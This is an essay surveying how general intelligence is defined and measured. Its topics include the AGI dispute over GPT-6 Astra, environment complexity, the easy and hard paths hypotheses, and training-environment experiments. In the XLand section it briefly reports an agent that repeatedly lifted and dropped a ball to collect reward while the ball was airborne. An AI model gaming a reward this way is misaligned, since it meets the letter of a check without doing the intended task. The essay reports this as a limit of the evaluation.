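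Spearman thought that *g* mattered less among more able people. In one of his comparisons, the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a group of normal ability. If the same were true of machines, *g* would weaken as they improved. Hernández-Orallo found no clear sign of this in either experiment. Jensen's statistical explanation for the human result is that able groups often vary less in overall ability. By the formula above, less variation in average scores goes with lower correlations, even if the mental processes are the same.

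### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". But he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. On September 6, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived." According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

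Marcus was right about the definitions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold. There was plenty of evidence of what Astra could do, but without a definition nobody could tell how much of it was relevant.

The AGI Society, a research organization, assessed Astra against many proposed tests, none of them generally accepted. Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Researchers had not directly evaluated it on some of the other tests. For the Turing test, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models.

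It also distinguished Astra's abilities from those of OpenAI's other systems. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify it. This distinction matters more for a claim about Astra than for Brockman's broader claim about an "AGI era".

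Some of the disagreements about Astra concern facts, and others concern definitions:

| Question of fact | Question of definition |
|---|---|
| How many actions does Astra need to learn an unfamiliar game? | Should its earlier training and computing costs also count? |
| Can Astra use what it learned last month? | Do notes saved by outside software count as its memory? |
| Could Astra make coffee in a stranger's home by controlling a robot? | Does general intelligence require control of a body? |
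| Can Astra do the ten tasks that Marcus has proposed? | Must a general intelligence be able to do them? |

The ten tasks come from a bet that Marcus made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. The two specified that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes a post about Astra in which Marcus said that, as far as he knew, no AI had completed any of the tasks.

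Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped Hendrycks and colleagues write the 2025 definition, which is based on CHC theory and compares AI with a well-educated adult, but he responded to Astra with the ten tasks. Forrester argues that several of these tasks are closer to tests of superintelligence. But the tasks come from an earlier bet, so Marcus did not invent a harder test after seeing Astra's results. The better criticism is that he has supported two standards that could give different answers. An AI could match a well-educated adult in every domain and still fail tasks that most well-educated adults would also fail.

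Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine how much the choice of definition affects the claim that existing systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on human abilities or learning efficiency did not. An economic definition could not settle the matter without evidence about how far AI was replacing workers.

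Part of that evidence is now out of date, because Aguilera Briones assessed learning efficiency using the low 2025 scores on ARC-AGI-2, before Astra's strong results on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who rejected the earlier claim because AI learned new tasks too slowly should reconsider. But the new results give no reason to reconsider for anyone who thinks AGI must have a body or who uses "general" only for correlations across a population.

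## Arguments about how complex a learner's environment must be

An agent can be tested in different environments from the ones it learned in, just as someone can take all their driving lessons in a quiet town and then pass a test in a busy city. Universal intelligence measures only how well an agent performs in the test environments. Silver and colleagues suggest that a reward in a rich enough environment would produce general intelligence, which is a claim about the environment an agent learns in. To assess that claim, we need to know what "rich" or "complex" means.

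### Three meanings of "complex"

An environment can be complex because it takes a long program to describe, is hard to do well in, or is varied.

Legg and Hutter distinguish complexity from difficulty, and consider a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. They imagine an environment where actions and observations are related in intricate ways, but the reward is always the maximum. The environment has a long description, and an agent would struggle to predict what it will see next. Because the reward never changes, however, the agent can get a perfect score by doing nothing. Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity, because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, which compares models of the whole environment and not just of the parts that affect reward.

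The rules of Go fit on a page, but it took researchers decades to write a program that could beat the best players. Yet Go would count as easy if we measured difficulty only by the length of the solution, because a short program can play perfectly by working through every possible continuation to the end of the game. No real computer could finish the calculation, because Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. The same method works for any finite game with short rules, so a world with a short description is difficult only for an agent with limited computing power. A more useful measure of difficulty is the length of the shortest good policy that runs in a reasonable time.

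An environment can vary endlessly without requiring complex behavior. For example, a short program can generate a new maze every day, but if the mazes have no loops, an agent can always find the exit by following the wall on one side.

| World | Long to describe | Hard to do well in | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intricate world that always pays the full reward | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Go | No | Yes | One game with one goal |
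| New loop-free maze every day | No | No | Yes |
| Lock with a fixed 1,000-digit combination | Yes | Yes | No |

The lock is difficult by Legg and Hutter's standard because any good policy has to contain the 1,000 digits, but memorizing them does not make an agent more general. None of the three properties is enough on its own to make broad ability worthwhile. The reward also has to depend on handling the variety, and there must be no simple strategy that works everywhere.

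It matters less whether we count the variety as one environment or many. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, point out that any set of environments can be treated as a single environment whose state includes a label for the current one.

### Easy paths and hard paths

An environment can reward general ability without producing it. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed this problem in terms of a *loss landscape*, where each location is one possible setting of a model's parameters and its height is the model's error on the training task. Training moves the model downhill in small steps. Ngo asked how much lower general models lie than narrow ones, and how easily training reaches the general ones. A model can get stuck in a valley where every small step leads uphill, even if a much deeper valley exists elsewhere.

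Suppose a model trains on 100 fixed mazes. A memorized list of routes solves 90 of them, a half-learned method of exploring solves 40, and the complete method solves all 100. A model that has memorized the routes would have to solve fewer mazes before it could solve more, so training may never lead it to the complete method. If the mazes are new each time, the memorized routes might solve only five, so even the half-learned method is an improvement.

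The *easy paths hypothesis* is that in many environments, training can easily produce general models that do much better than narrow ones. The *hard paths hypothesis* is that such environments are rare, even among complex ones made up of many tasks. If so, researchers would need to find environments with special features that keep models from learning only narrow skills, such as competition with other learners, realistic simulations or particular kinds of human feedback. The hard paths hypothesis could be true even if the best possible agent in most environments would be a general one.

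Ngo's main evidence was the history of AI. Many people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Researchers then built programs that could beat the best players at chess and Go, and do very well at the strategy video game *StarCraft*, but each program was useful only in its own game. This shows that researchers are poor at guessing which tasks require general intelligence. It is weaker evidence about the paths by which training might lead to general intelligence, because if a narrow program can play chess as well as a general one, being general gives no advantage that training could select for.

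Human evolution shows that an environment can produce intelligence without being designed to. Ngo argued that this doesn't show such environments are common, because only intelligent observers can ask the question, and they would find that their own ancestors' environment was sufficient however rare such environments were.

Ngo imagined giving an animal species as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or using more energy, and letting its brain evolve for 100 million years while its body stayed the same. Ngo expected most species to gain some narrow skills but not to reach the level of advanced mathematics. Many species are solitary, and many could not use complex tools even if they thought of them. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody can run the experiment. We would also learn little about unrelated environments from the answer for chimpanzees, because chimpanzees share so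 much of our evolutionary history.

### What GPT-3 changed

Some readers of Ngo's argument objected that environments were not what was holding AI back. They said that the lack of a good simulator had never been the obstacle to mastering Go, and that no single program could yet play all the Atari games well. Ngo answered that existing environments could be unsolved and still be the wrong ones. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future.

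Another objection was that AI can skip some of the hardest parts of evolution. Language is of little use to the first animal that has it, because there is nobody to talk to, but an AI system can learn from human language right away. Ngo accepted this objection, which is probably the strongest.

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, but it could do many tasks it had not been trained for. One reader, who had expected general AI to take a long time partly because of the hard paths hypothesis, began to expect it sooner. Ngo also concluded that the environment mattered less than he had thought, but still found it plausible that models trained only on text would stop improving before they could reason well.

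Language models have since become good at reasoning. However, developers also trained the later models by rewarding correct answers to difficult problems, so their success does not show that predicting text would have been enough. Text is also an unusual environment. It contains explanations, plans and arguments that people, who were already intelligent, took thousands of years to produce, and learning from it may be easy only because they had already done the hard work.

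### Changing environments and the evolution of cognition

Philosophers and biologists have asked a similar question about animals. In *Naturalism and teleology*, the opening chapter of a 1996 book, Godfrey-Smith (2012) proposes the *environmental complexity thesis*, that the function of cognition is to help an agent cope with complex surroundings. The thesis does not imply that every complex environment produces cognition; bacteria, for example, live on the same planet as us and have not evolved brains.

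The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that complex behaviour, or a complex mechanism behind it, helps an organism respond well when its environment varies. According to Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, natural selection may favour innate behaviour if the environment stays the same, and learning if it changes noticeably between generations but slowly within one. For example, if berries grow in the same valley for a million years, an animal can inherit a habit of going there. If they move every 50 years, an animal that lives for 20 years does better by learning where they are. If they move at random every hour, learning where they were doesn't help the animal find them, so more variety does not always favour more learning.

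Researchers have applied this idea to human origins. Older theories emphasized a particular change in East Africa, such as the spread of savannah. Later ones emphasize repeated swings in climate, which would have favoured generalists over specialists. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier add that organisms make each other's environments more complex. Predators and prey adapt to each other, groups compete, and tools and language create new problems to solve. A fairly simple environment could therefore become much more complex as its inhabitants learn.

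They also describe a growing consensus that "intelligence is only as general as its environment requires". Taken literally, this is too strong, because people can prove theorems even though no ancestral environment required it. The abilities that an environment favours may be useful far beyond it, but it is hard to say when they will be.

### Why an intelligence test is a poor guide

Clune (2019) argues in *AI-GAs* that searching for environments that produce general intelligence by selecting for intelligence test scores is unlikely to work, even with a good test. In such a search, a computer would generate environments, train a learner in each one, test the learners and keep the environments that produced the best scores.

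One problem is that the test may give no signal. Clune borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine trying to breed bacteria for human-level intelligence by selecting those with the best IQ scores. Every bacterium scores zero, so there is no basis for selection. The signal may also be misleading, because the steps towards a distant goal often do not resemble it. Rewarding engineers in 1900 for heating food faster would have produced better stoves, not the microwave oven, which came from research on radar.

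The lack of a signal to guide a search is a bigger problem for IQ tests than for universal intelligence, which gives most weight to very simple environments. Even a crude learner scores higher in these environments than an agent that acts at random, so a search could begin there. But universal intelligence can still mislead the search, because an agent with a longer memory may learn more slowly at first and score lower, even though it is a step towards greater ability. Clune accepts that a target is useful when the learner is already close to it.

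For ambitious goals, Clune prefers an *open-ended* search, which keeps generating new challenges along with agents that can solve them. Evolution worked this way, without any goal of producing intelligence. Trees created opportunities for vines, and gazelles for cheetahs. Clune considers evolution proof that the approach can work, and it is. But Ngo's point about observers applies here too, because we do not know how many planets had open-ended evolution and produced nothing more intelligent than a fish.

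Clune also argues that competition between learners is not enough if the rest of the world stays fixed. A program that plays Go against itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, but it will never learn to drive or write poetry.

Jiang and colleagues make a similar argument about all fixed sources of training data. They define one model as more general than another, for a given set of tasks, if it reaches a passing standard on more of them and does at least as well on those the other model passes. They argue that a system will keep becoming more general if and only if it keeps looking for new data and tasks beyond those it already has.

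Their example is a virtual assistant that shops online. It finds good deals on Amazon, so it visits Amazon more often, collects more data about Amazon's pages and gets better at using them. Eventually it stops visiting other shops, even if their prices are lower. Giving the assistant more experience of its own choosing makes the problem worse.

Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing training environments where the agent does not already succeed fully, can learn efficiently, and learns nothing that conflicts with what works elsewhere. A child who can add learns little from more addition and almost nothing from calculus, but may be ready for multiplication. By this account, the level of complexity that helps a learner become general depends on what it can already do, and rises as it improves.

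The argument is convincing for systems that must keep improving, since any fixed set of tasks eventually runs out. It does not rule out that a system trained on fixed data could already be very general. A large enough data set could teach a model how to learn, and the model could then handle new tasks without further training.

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton go further and argue that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", a view they call the *big world hypothesis* (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), such an agent could not represent the best policy even with infinite data. It has to use an approximation that suits its current surroundings and keep learning as they change.

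In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls the hypothesis obvious because the world contains many other agents. If each of them is as complex as you are, you cannot hold a full model of them all. Sutton also argues that any simulator is tiny compared with the world, so an agent trained in one will meet things the simulator left out. The interviewer objects that some self-driving car companies trained their systems mainly in simulation. Javed replies that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators whenever they differed too much from real roads. His reply is a good argument that simulators take a lot of effort to maintain, but it also shows that they can work when people maintain them.

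Larger computers will not necessarily make the world "small" relative to a learner's memory. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models a decision-maker with limited memory as both its memory and the number of possible states of the world grow. The best achievable losses shrink to zero only if memory grows faster than the number of states. For example, if memory grows from 100 units to 10,000 while the number of states grows from 100 to 1,000, memory per state rises from 1 unit to 10. If the number of states instead grows from 100 to 100,000, memory per state falls to 0.1.

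Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, treat the agent as part of the world. Their example is the Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. These rules can simulate any computer, so a patch of the grid could in principle contain an agent, and the grid would always be larger than that patch.

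They also prove that an agent in their setting does worse if it stops learning. But their agents have an unusual goal, called *interactivity*, which favours behaviour that keeps getting more complex while remaining predictable from past experience, so they have to keep learning almost by definition. The size of the world matters only to the extent that the agent's rewards depend on the world's details. An agent that plays the coin-guessing game lives in the same enormous universe, but it can do well with a simple count of past tosses. Legg and Hutter's world of constant reward is an extreme case, because nothing the agent learns can change its reward.

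*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the hypothesis with the more optimistic *platonic representation hypothesis*, that different AI models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. If this is right, an agent trained on enough varied simulations might be able to act in the real world without further training. The two hypotheses are partly compatible, since a model could learn the general laws of a city's traffic and still need to find out which street is closed today.

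### What general competence implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had earlier argued that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model, because an agent can use the world as its own model.

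The argument assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent's goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the kettle", or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would.

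Their proof shows how to extract predictions from the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. We ask the agent to pull it 50 times, but first to press one of two buttons to choose its goal, either that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. A perfect agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 14 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 15. We can infer the 30% probability from this switch at 15 out of 50, even if nothing inside the agent looks like a model of the door.

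If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 50%, a perfect agent at depth 51 gives an estimate within 10 percentage points of the true value. An agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect one reaches the same accuracy at depth 101. Long plans therefore require accurate predictions even from an agent that often fails. But for an event with a probability of 1%, the error at depth 51 can be about 2 percentage points, so the agent may not distinguish the event from one that never happens.

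Agents that consider only the next step are an exception. To choose between two levers, such an agent needs to know only which is more likely to work, not the exact probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover those probabilities from its choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see the whole state.

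The theorem covers an agent with many goals in one environment, whereas Legg and Hutter require success in many environments. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge. For example, if a kettle's light always comes on when the water boils, an agent can make tea without knowing whether the light causes the boiling, but it needs to know this once someone removes the bulb.

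The theorem holds however the agent acquired its abilities, even if an engineer wrote the whole policy by hand, so it cannot show which environments produce those abilities. The theorem also sets no minimum complexity for the environment, because an agent in a world of three states can meet the conditions with a model of three states.

Richens and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their result could explain away some theories of how human-like thinking evolved, such as those that emphasize uncertain food supplies or complex societies. If animals had to solve simple navigation problems at the first attempt or die, the successful ones would need a world model, which could then support planning and other abilities. The theorem does imply that they would need one, but it does not show that any animals would succeed. A species facing those problems might find a narrow trick that was good enough,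 or die out before it learned to plan.

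## Experiments on how training environments affect generality

Researchers can test directly whether richer environments produce more general learners by training similar learners in different environments and comparing them on new tasks. They have run many such experiments, but have varied different things. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three practices that people call "environment scaling": gathering more experience of the same tasks, adding new tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with different rules. For someone learning board games, these might be playing more chess, solving chess puzzles, and playing Go for the first time.

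### DeepMind's generated worlds

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021) trained agents in XLand, a DeepMind program that generates 3D worlds and games to play in them. Each task has a landscape, movable objects, up to three players and a goal for each player, such as holding a purple sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight. An episode lasts 900 steps, and the agent earns a reward at each step on which it meets its goal.

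Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so Stooke and colleagues trained their agent only on tasks where it rarely scored high, it usually beat a player that acted at random, and the random player did badly. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve. It could also play hide-and-seek and capture the flag, neither of which was in its training.

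When Stooke and colleagues turned off this selection and kept the rest of the method, the score that the agent exceeded on nine tasks out of ten fell by about 65%. The agent had the same huge range of tasks available but learned much less without a suitable order. This favours the hard paths hypothesis, that variety and complexity are usually not enough without some special feature.

However, earning some reward is a low standard, because reward on one step out of 900 is enough. In a test where the agent had to keep a ball from rolling down a slope, an earlier version repeatedly lifted the ball and dropped it, earning reward only while the ball was in the air. All the tests also used the same controls and physics as the training. Stooke and colleagues did not compare small sets of training tasks with large ones.

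DeepMind made that comparison in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which describes a successor called Adaptive Agent. The new version of XLand could hide rules from the player. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might be replaced by a purple cube when they came close together. The agent tried each task several times and remembered its earlier attempts, so it could experiment first and then use what it had learned. This is a form of *meta-learning*, in which training on many tasks teaches a network how to learn a new one.

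One group of agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks, made by combining 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games. Another trained on a pool of 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Agents of the same size did better on unseen tasks after training on the larger pool, especially on the tasks they found hardest. The larger of two networks gained more from the larger pool, so it may have overfit even with 200 million tasks. The larger pool had at least ten times as many worlds and ten times as many games, so we cannot tell which increase mattered.

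The researchers also compared two pools of tasks that were equal in size but different in complexity. Tasks on flat ground, for example, are usually simpler than tasks on uneven ground. Enlarging the network helped less when the tasks were simple. This is close to a direct test of whether complexity matters, but the researchers tested each group of agents on its own kind of task. The larger networks may have gained little in the simple worlds only because small networks already did well there. To show that complex worlds produce more general agents, the researchers would have had to give both groups the same tests.

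Adaptive Agent improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as human players on 30 hand-written tasks. It failed at one task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Jiang and colleagues had warned of this kind of gap, arguing that even a simulator with adjustable settings can offer only the experiences its designers built it to simulate.

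Choosing tasks at random again worked much worse than choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, which is more evidence that variety alone is not enough. But both successful selection methods were automatic and fairly simple, so researchers did not need to know much about the individual tasks to find this path, even if it was a hard one.

### Training on random programs

If universal intelligence is the right definition, random programs seem like an ideal training set, because they can produce every computable pattern and produce simple ones more often. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks to predict the output of random programs one symbol at a time. They generated the programs in a variant of BF, the tiny language used in the AIQ test, and ran each one for up to 1,000 steps. In theory, a large enough network that learned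 perfectly from unlimited data of this kind would match Solomonoff induction.

Larger networks predicted the programs' output better. Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested the networks on 15 algorithmic tasks outside the training data, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Training improved the best networks' accuracy only slightly.

A random program is very unlikely to print the works of Shakespeare. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that a designer can make some programs more likely without losing universality, as long as every program still has some chance of appearing. One such change produced 137 times as many "interesting" programs. This freedom makes the choice of reference machine a problem for measuring intelligence, but it is useful in training because the designer can favour programs that resemble the tasks people care about.

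Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, help to explain why training on everything may transfer poorly. They consider a predictor that is slightly worse than the ideal one. Its extra loss, averaged over the training environments, is at most η bits in total. For an environment with weight w, they prove that

total squared error ≤ about 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The error is the sum, over all steps, of the squared gaps between the predicted and true probabilities. Suppose η is only 0.01 and the environment has a weight of one in a million. The ideal predictor's error is then at most about 14, while the slightly worse predictor's error is at most about 11,000. Li and Teng show that errors of this order can occur by building predictors that guess at random after an opening that almost never appears in training. Those guesses hardly affect the average loss, but they cause large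 errors in an environment that always begins that way.

Averaged over the training environments, the extra error is only proportional to η. A network can therefore do very well on average and still fail badly on rare tasks. Li and Teng also cover tests with a different mix of environments from training. If no environment is more than C times as common in the tests as in training, the upper bound on the error due to the mismatch and imperfect training grows in proportion to log C + Cη. If a kind of task makes up one in a million random programs but one in a hundred test questions, C is at least 10,000. Such a mismatch could explain the weak transfer that Grau-Moya and colleagues found, although their networks may also have been too small or had too little training. The theorems apply only to prediction.

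### Cellular automata of graded complexity

Random programs vary in many ways at once. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, used much simpler sources of data and ranked them by complexity. Each was a *cellular automaton*, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next colour for each of the eight ways to colour three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Under some rules, the row soon becomes uniform or repeats itself, while others make it look almost random, and a few produce intricate structures.

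Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on the patterns from each rule they chose. They then froze its inner layers and trained only the input and output layers on new tasks. The complexity of the patterns correlated at 0.73 with how quickly the model learned an easy shape puzzle, at 0.39 with how quickly it learned a hard one, and at 0.44 with its accuracy at predicting chess moves. Complexity therefore accounts for about half the variance on the easy puzzle, but less than a fifth on each of the other two tasks.

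Every rule fits in eight bits, so Kolmogorov complexity can hardly explain these differences. The rules varied in how complicated their behaviour looked. A model could predict any of the automata perfectly by applying the rule to the latest row, but models trained on more complex patterns also used earlier rows. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using earlier rows made what the models learned more reusable.

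They conclude that performance peaks at intermediate complexity, between order and chaos. The evidence that data can be too simple is stronger than the evidence that it can be too complex. Models trained on some chaotic rules did poorly on the hard puzzle and chess, but on average, chaotic rules still prepared models better for the puzzles than uniform or repetitive rules did.

Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity". Their experiment is too narrow to establish this. The models needed further training for every new task, including up to 10,000 rounds on the hard puzzle. Each model also saw only one rule, so the experiment did not test exposure to a variety of rules.

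### Automata before text

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, combined the two. They used 12 by 12 grids in which each cell had one of ten states. A new, randomly generated neural network set the rule for each training sequence, so a model had to work out the rule from earlier steps to predict the sequence. They trained language models on 164 million *tokens* (the units a model reads) of this data and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code.

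They measured the results by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when predicting the next token, so lower is better. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the automata ended with 6% lower perplexity on web text than one trained without them, and it reached the other model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast. The automata made up less than 0.2% of its training data.

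In another comparison, models began with 1.6 billion tokens of text instead, almost ten times as much data. The models that began with automata still ended with about 5% lower perplexity. Automata gave models practice at something different from the text training that followed, while the extra text only added more of the same, so the result does not mean that automata are better than text.

The gains on reasoning tests were uneven. Models trained first on automata solved 36.5% of a varied set of reasoning tasks within four tries, compared with 25.9% for models trained only on text. On school mathematics problems, they solved 37.9% within 32 tries, compared with 36.6%. The gain on a programming test was not statistically significant.

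Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how much the compression program gzip could shrink the automata's output. The most useful automata for web text produced output that gzip could not shrink to less than half its original size. For code, the best automata's output shrank to 30–40%. Code shrinks to about 32% and web text to 60–70%, so the most useful output was about as complex as the data the model trained on next. This counts against the idea that one level of complexity is best for learning in general.

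A larger set of possible rules did not always help either. With two states per cell, the models kept improving as they saw more automata, but with 10 or 15 states the gains levelled off. Lee and colleagues suggest that the smaller set of rules may have contained more consistent patterns. The results support a modest version of the easy paths hypothesis, because the models learned something broadly useful from easily generated data with no human content. But all the models went on to train on billions of tokens of human writing or code, so the experiment does not show how much they could learn from automata alone.

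### Language models in many task environments

After training a language model on text, developers often improve it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used this stage in *RLVE* to test the effect of training on a variety of environments. They wrote 400 environments, each a program that generates endless problems of one type and checks the answers. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers. In others, it solves a Sudoku or finds a function with a given derivative.

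Four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, were trained in 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested on 50 others. All four did better on the unseen environments as the number of training environments grew. A single environment can supply unlimited problems, so the gain came from the variety of problem types and not just the number of problems. This is some of the clearest evidence that variety in training helps models handle new environments.

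A larger set of training environments is also more likely to include one that closely resembles a test environment. For instance, a model that has practised finding the shortest route through a network may do well at finding the longest one. The models may therefore have improved because their training included more problems like those in the test, not because they became better at unfamiliar problems. Measuring the gains on the test environments that least resembled any training environment would help to separate these explanations.

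Zeng and colleagues also tested models on six existing benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic. They began with a model that had stopped improving on its original set of about 136,000 problems. Training it in all 400 environments raised its average score by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised the score by only 0.49 points, despite using over three times as much computing. The gain from the new training extended well beyond the 400 environments. However, the new training differed from the old in its problems, its variety and the way it set difficulty, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

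Zeng and colleagues tested difficulty separately. In their method, each environment starts with its easiest problems and moves up a level when the model gets at least 90% right. When they fixed the difficulty of a sorting task at a low level, the model mastered it and stopped learning. When they allowed a very wide range, most problems were too hard to be useful. Adjusting the difficulty improved results on the unseen environments too. This agrees with the XLand results and with Jiang and colleagues' view that the right level of challenge depends on what the learner can already do.

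Other experiments support the same conclusion but isolate the effect of variety less well. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic ones from four environments. The synthetic problems led to better results on mathematics tests, although all the training was about code. But the two sets differed in the source of their problems as well as in the number of environments.

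*EnvFactory* (2026) trained models to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 environments. Scores on a separate test of tool use rose with each added set of environments, but by less the second time. The paper interprets this as diminishing returns, perhaps because the later environments overlapped with earlier ones. However, the first set added 25 environments and the second only 10, so even if every environment had helped equally, the second gain would have been only 40% as large as the first.

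These tests mostly measure how well a model solves new problems, not how well it learns from them. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a design that measures learning. A language model trains on games such as Minesweeper and blackjack, then plays different games, such as Mastermind and mazes, over several episodes. The best strategies differ so much between games that the model has to work out a new strategy for each game as it plays, as in ARC-AGI-3.

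All these models had learned from human text and could read instructions, do arithmetic and write code before the reinforcement learning began. The experiments therefore show that varied environments can broaden or sharpen the abilities of a fairly general learner, but not that such environments could create one. This leaves the question of easy versus hard paths unresolved.

### Where the complexity of text lies

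The most general AI systems so far began by learning to predict human text. Text is not an interactive environment, since a wrong prediction does not change what comes next, but it still seems to be a better source of general ability than any of the simulated worlds. Possible explanations are that text itself has the right kind of structure, that it describes a complex world, or that complex minds wrote it.

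Lee and colleagues propose that text is useful for training because of its underlying structure more than its meaning, and the benefit from automata is some evidence for this. But the relevant structure cannot just be resistance to compression. Shuffling all the words in a novel would make it harder to compress, yet a model would learn much less from it. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they shuffled the order of the rows in their automata, which made the models slower to learn the easy puzzle.

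The world's complexity certainly contributes to a model's generality. A model cannot predict a tide table well, for example, without learning some regularities of the tides. But if the world's complexity were all that mattered, recordings of tides, streets and animals should be at least as useful for training as writing about them, because recordings leave out far less. Testing this would require training similar models on text and on raw recordings, with equal computing power, and giving both the same tasks.

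Chess can help separate the complexity of an environment from the complexity of the minds acting in it. Random legal games and grandmaster games follow the same rules, but only a model that predicts the grandmasters' moves can benefit from learning about threats and plans, because the extra complexity comes from the players. Much writing also reflects the choices of the person who produced it. A proof or a repair manual records which facts somebody thought were relevant and which steps they took, and a model can learn from those choices without having to discover them.

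Text is therefore probably so useful mainly because human minds produced it, although those minds developed by dealing with the world. If so, the success of language models is only weak evidence for the easy paths hypothesis, because people had already done much of the thinking that the text records.

The choice of test tasks may also explain text's lead. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that people wrote the text, so it matches the tasks that people want done. Researchers mostly test generality on such tasks. In Li and Teng's terms, C is much smaller for a model trained on text than for one trained on random programs. Text may be an exceptionally good source of *human* generality but not the best preparation for the whole range of environments in Legg and Hutter's definition.

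### The missing comparison

The main experiments differ in what they varied, whether the learners also trained on human text, and how similar the tests were to the training.

| Experiment | What varied | Human text | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues | How the researchers chose tasks | No | New games in the same simulator |
| *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* | Number, complexity and choice of tasks | No | New games in the same simulator |
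| Grau-Moya and colleagues | Source of data, type and size of network | No | Algorithmic tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Complexity of one rule | No | Puzzles and chess, after more training |
| Lee and colleagues | Complexity and number of cell states | Afterwards | Text, mathematics and code, after more training |
| Zeng and colleagues | Number of environments, difficulty | Beforehand | New environments and outside benchmarks |

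None of these experiments varied the complexity and variety of the training worlds independently, without using human text, and then gave every learner the same tests from outside those worlds. The simplest version would train four groups of identical networks for the same number of steps: one in a few simple worlds, one in many simple worlds, one in a few complex worlds and one in many complex worlds. If the networks from many simple worlds did as well on the tests as those from many complex ones, variety would matter more than complexity. Training each group with and without a curriculum would show whether broad ability depends on the order of the tasks.

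The experiment would also need networks of several sizes, because the larger one in DeepMind's study gained more from extra tasks. It would need many levels of complexity too. DeepMind compared two task pools, and Zeng and colleagues compared four sets of environments. Two or four points are enough to show that more variety helps, but too few to show whether general ability grows gradually or appears only once an environment passes some threshold.

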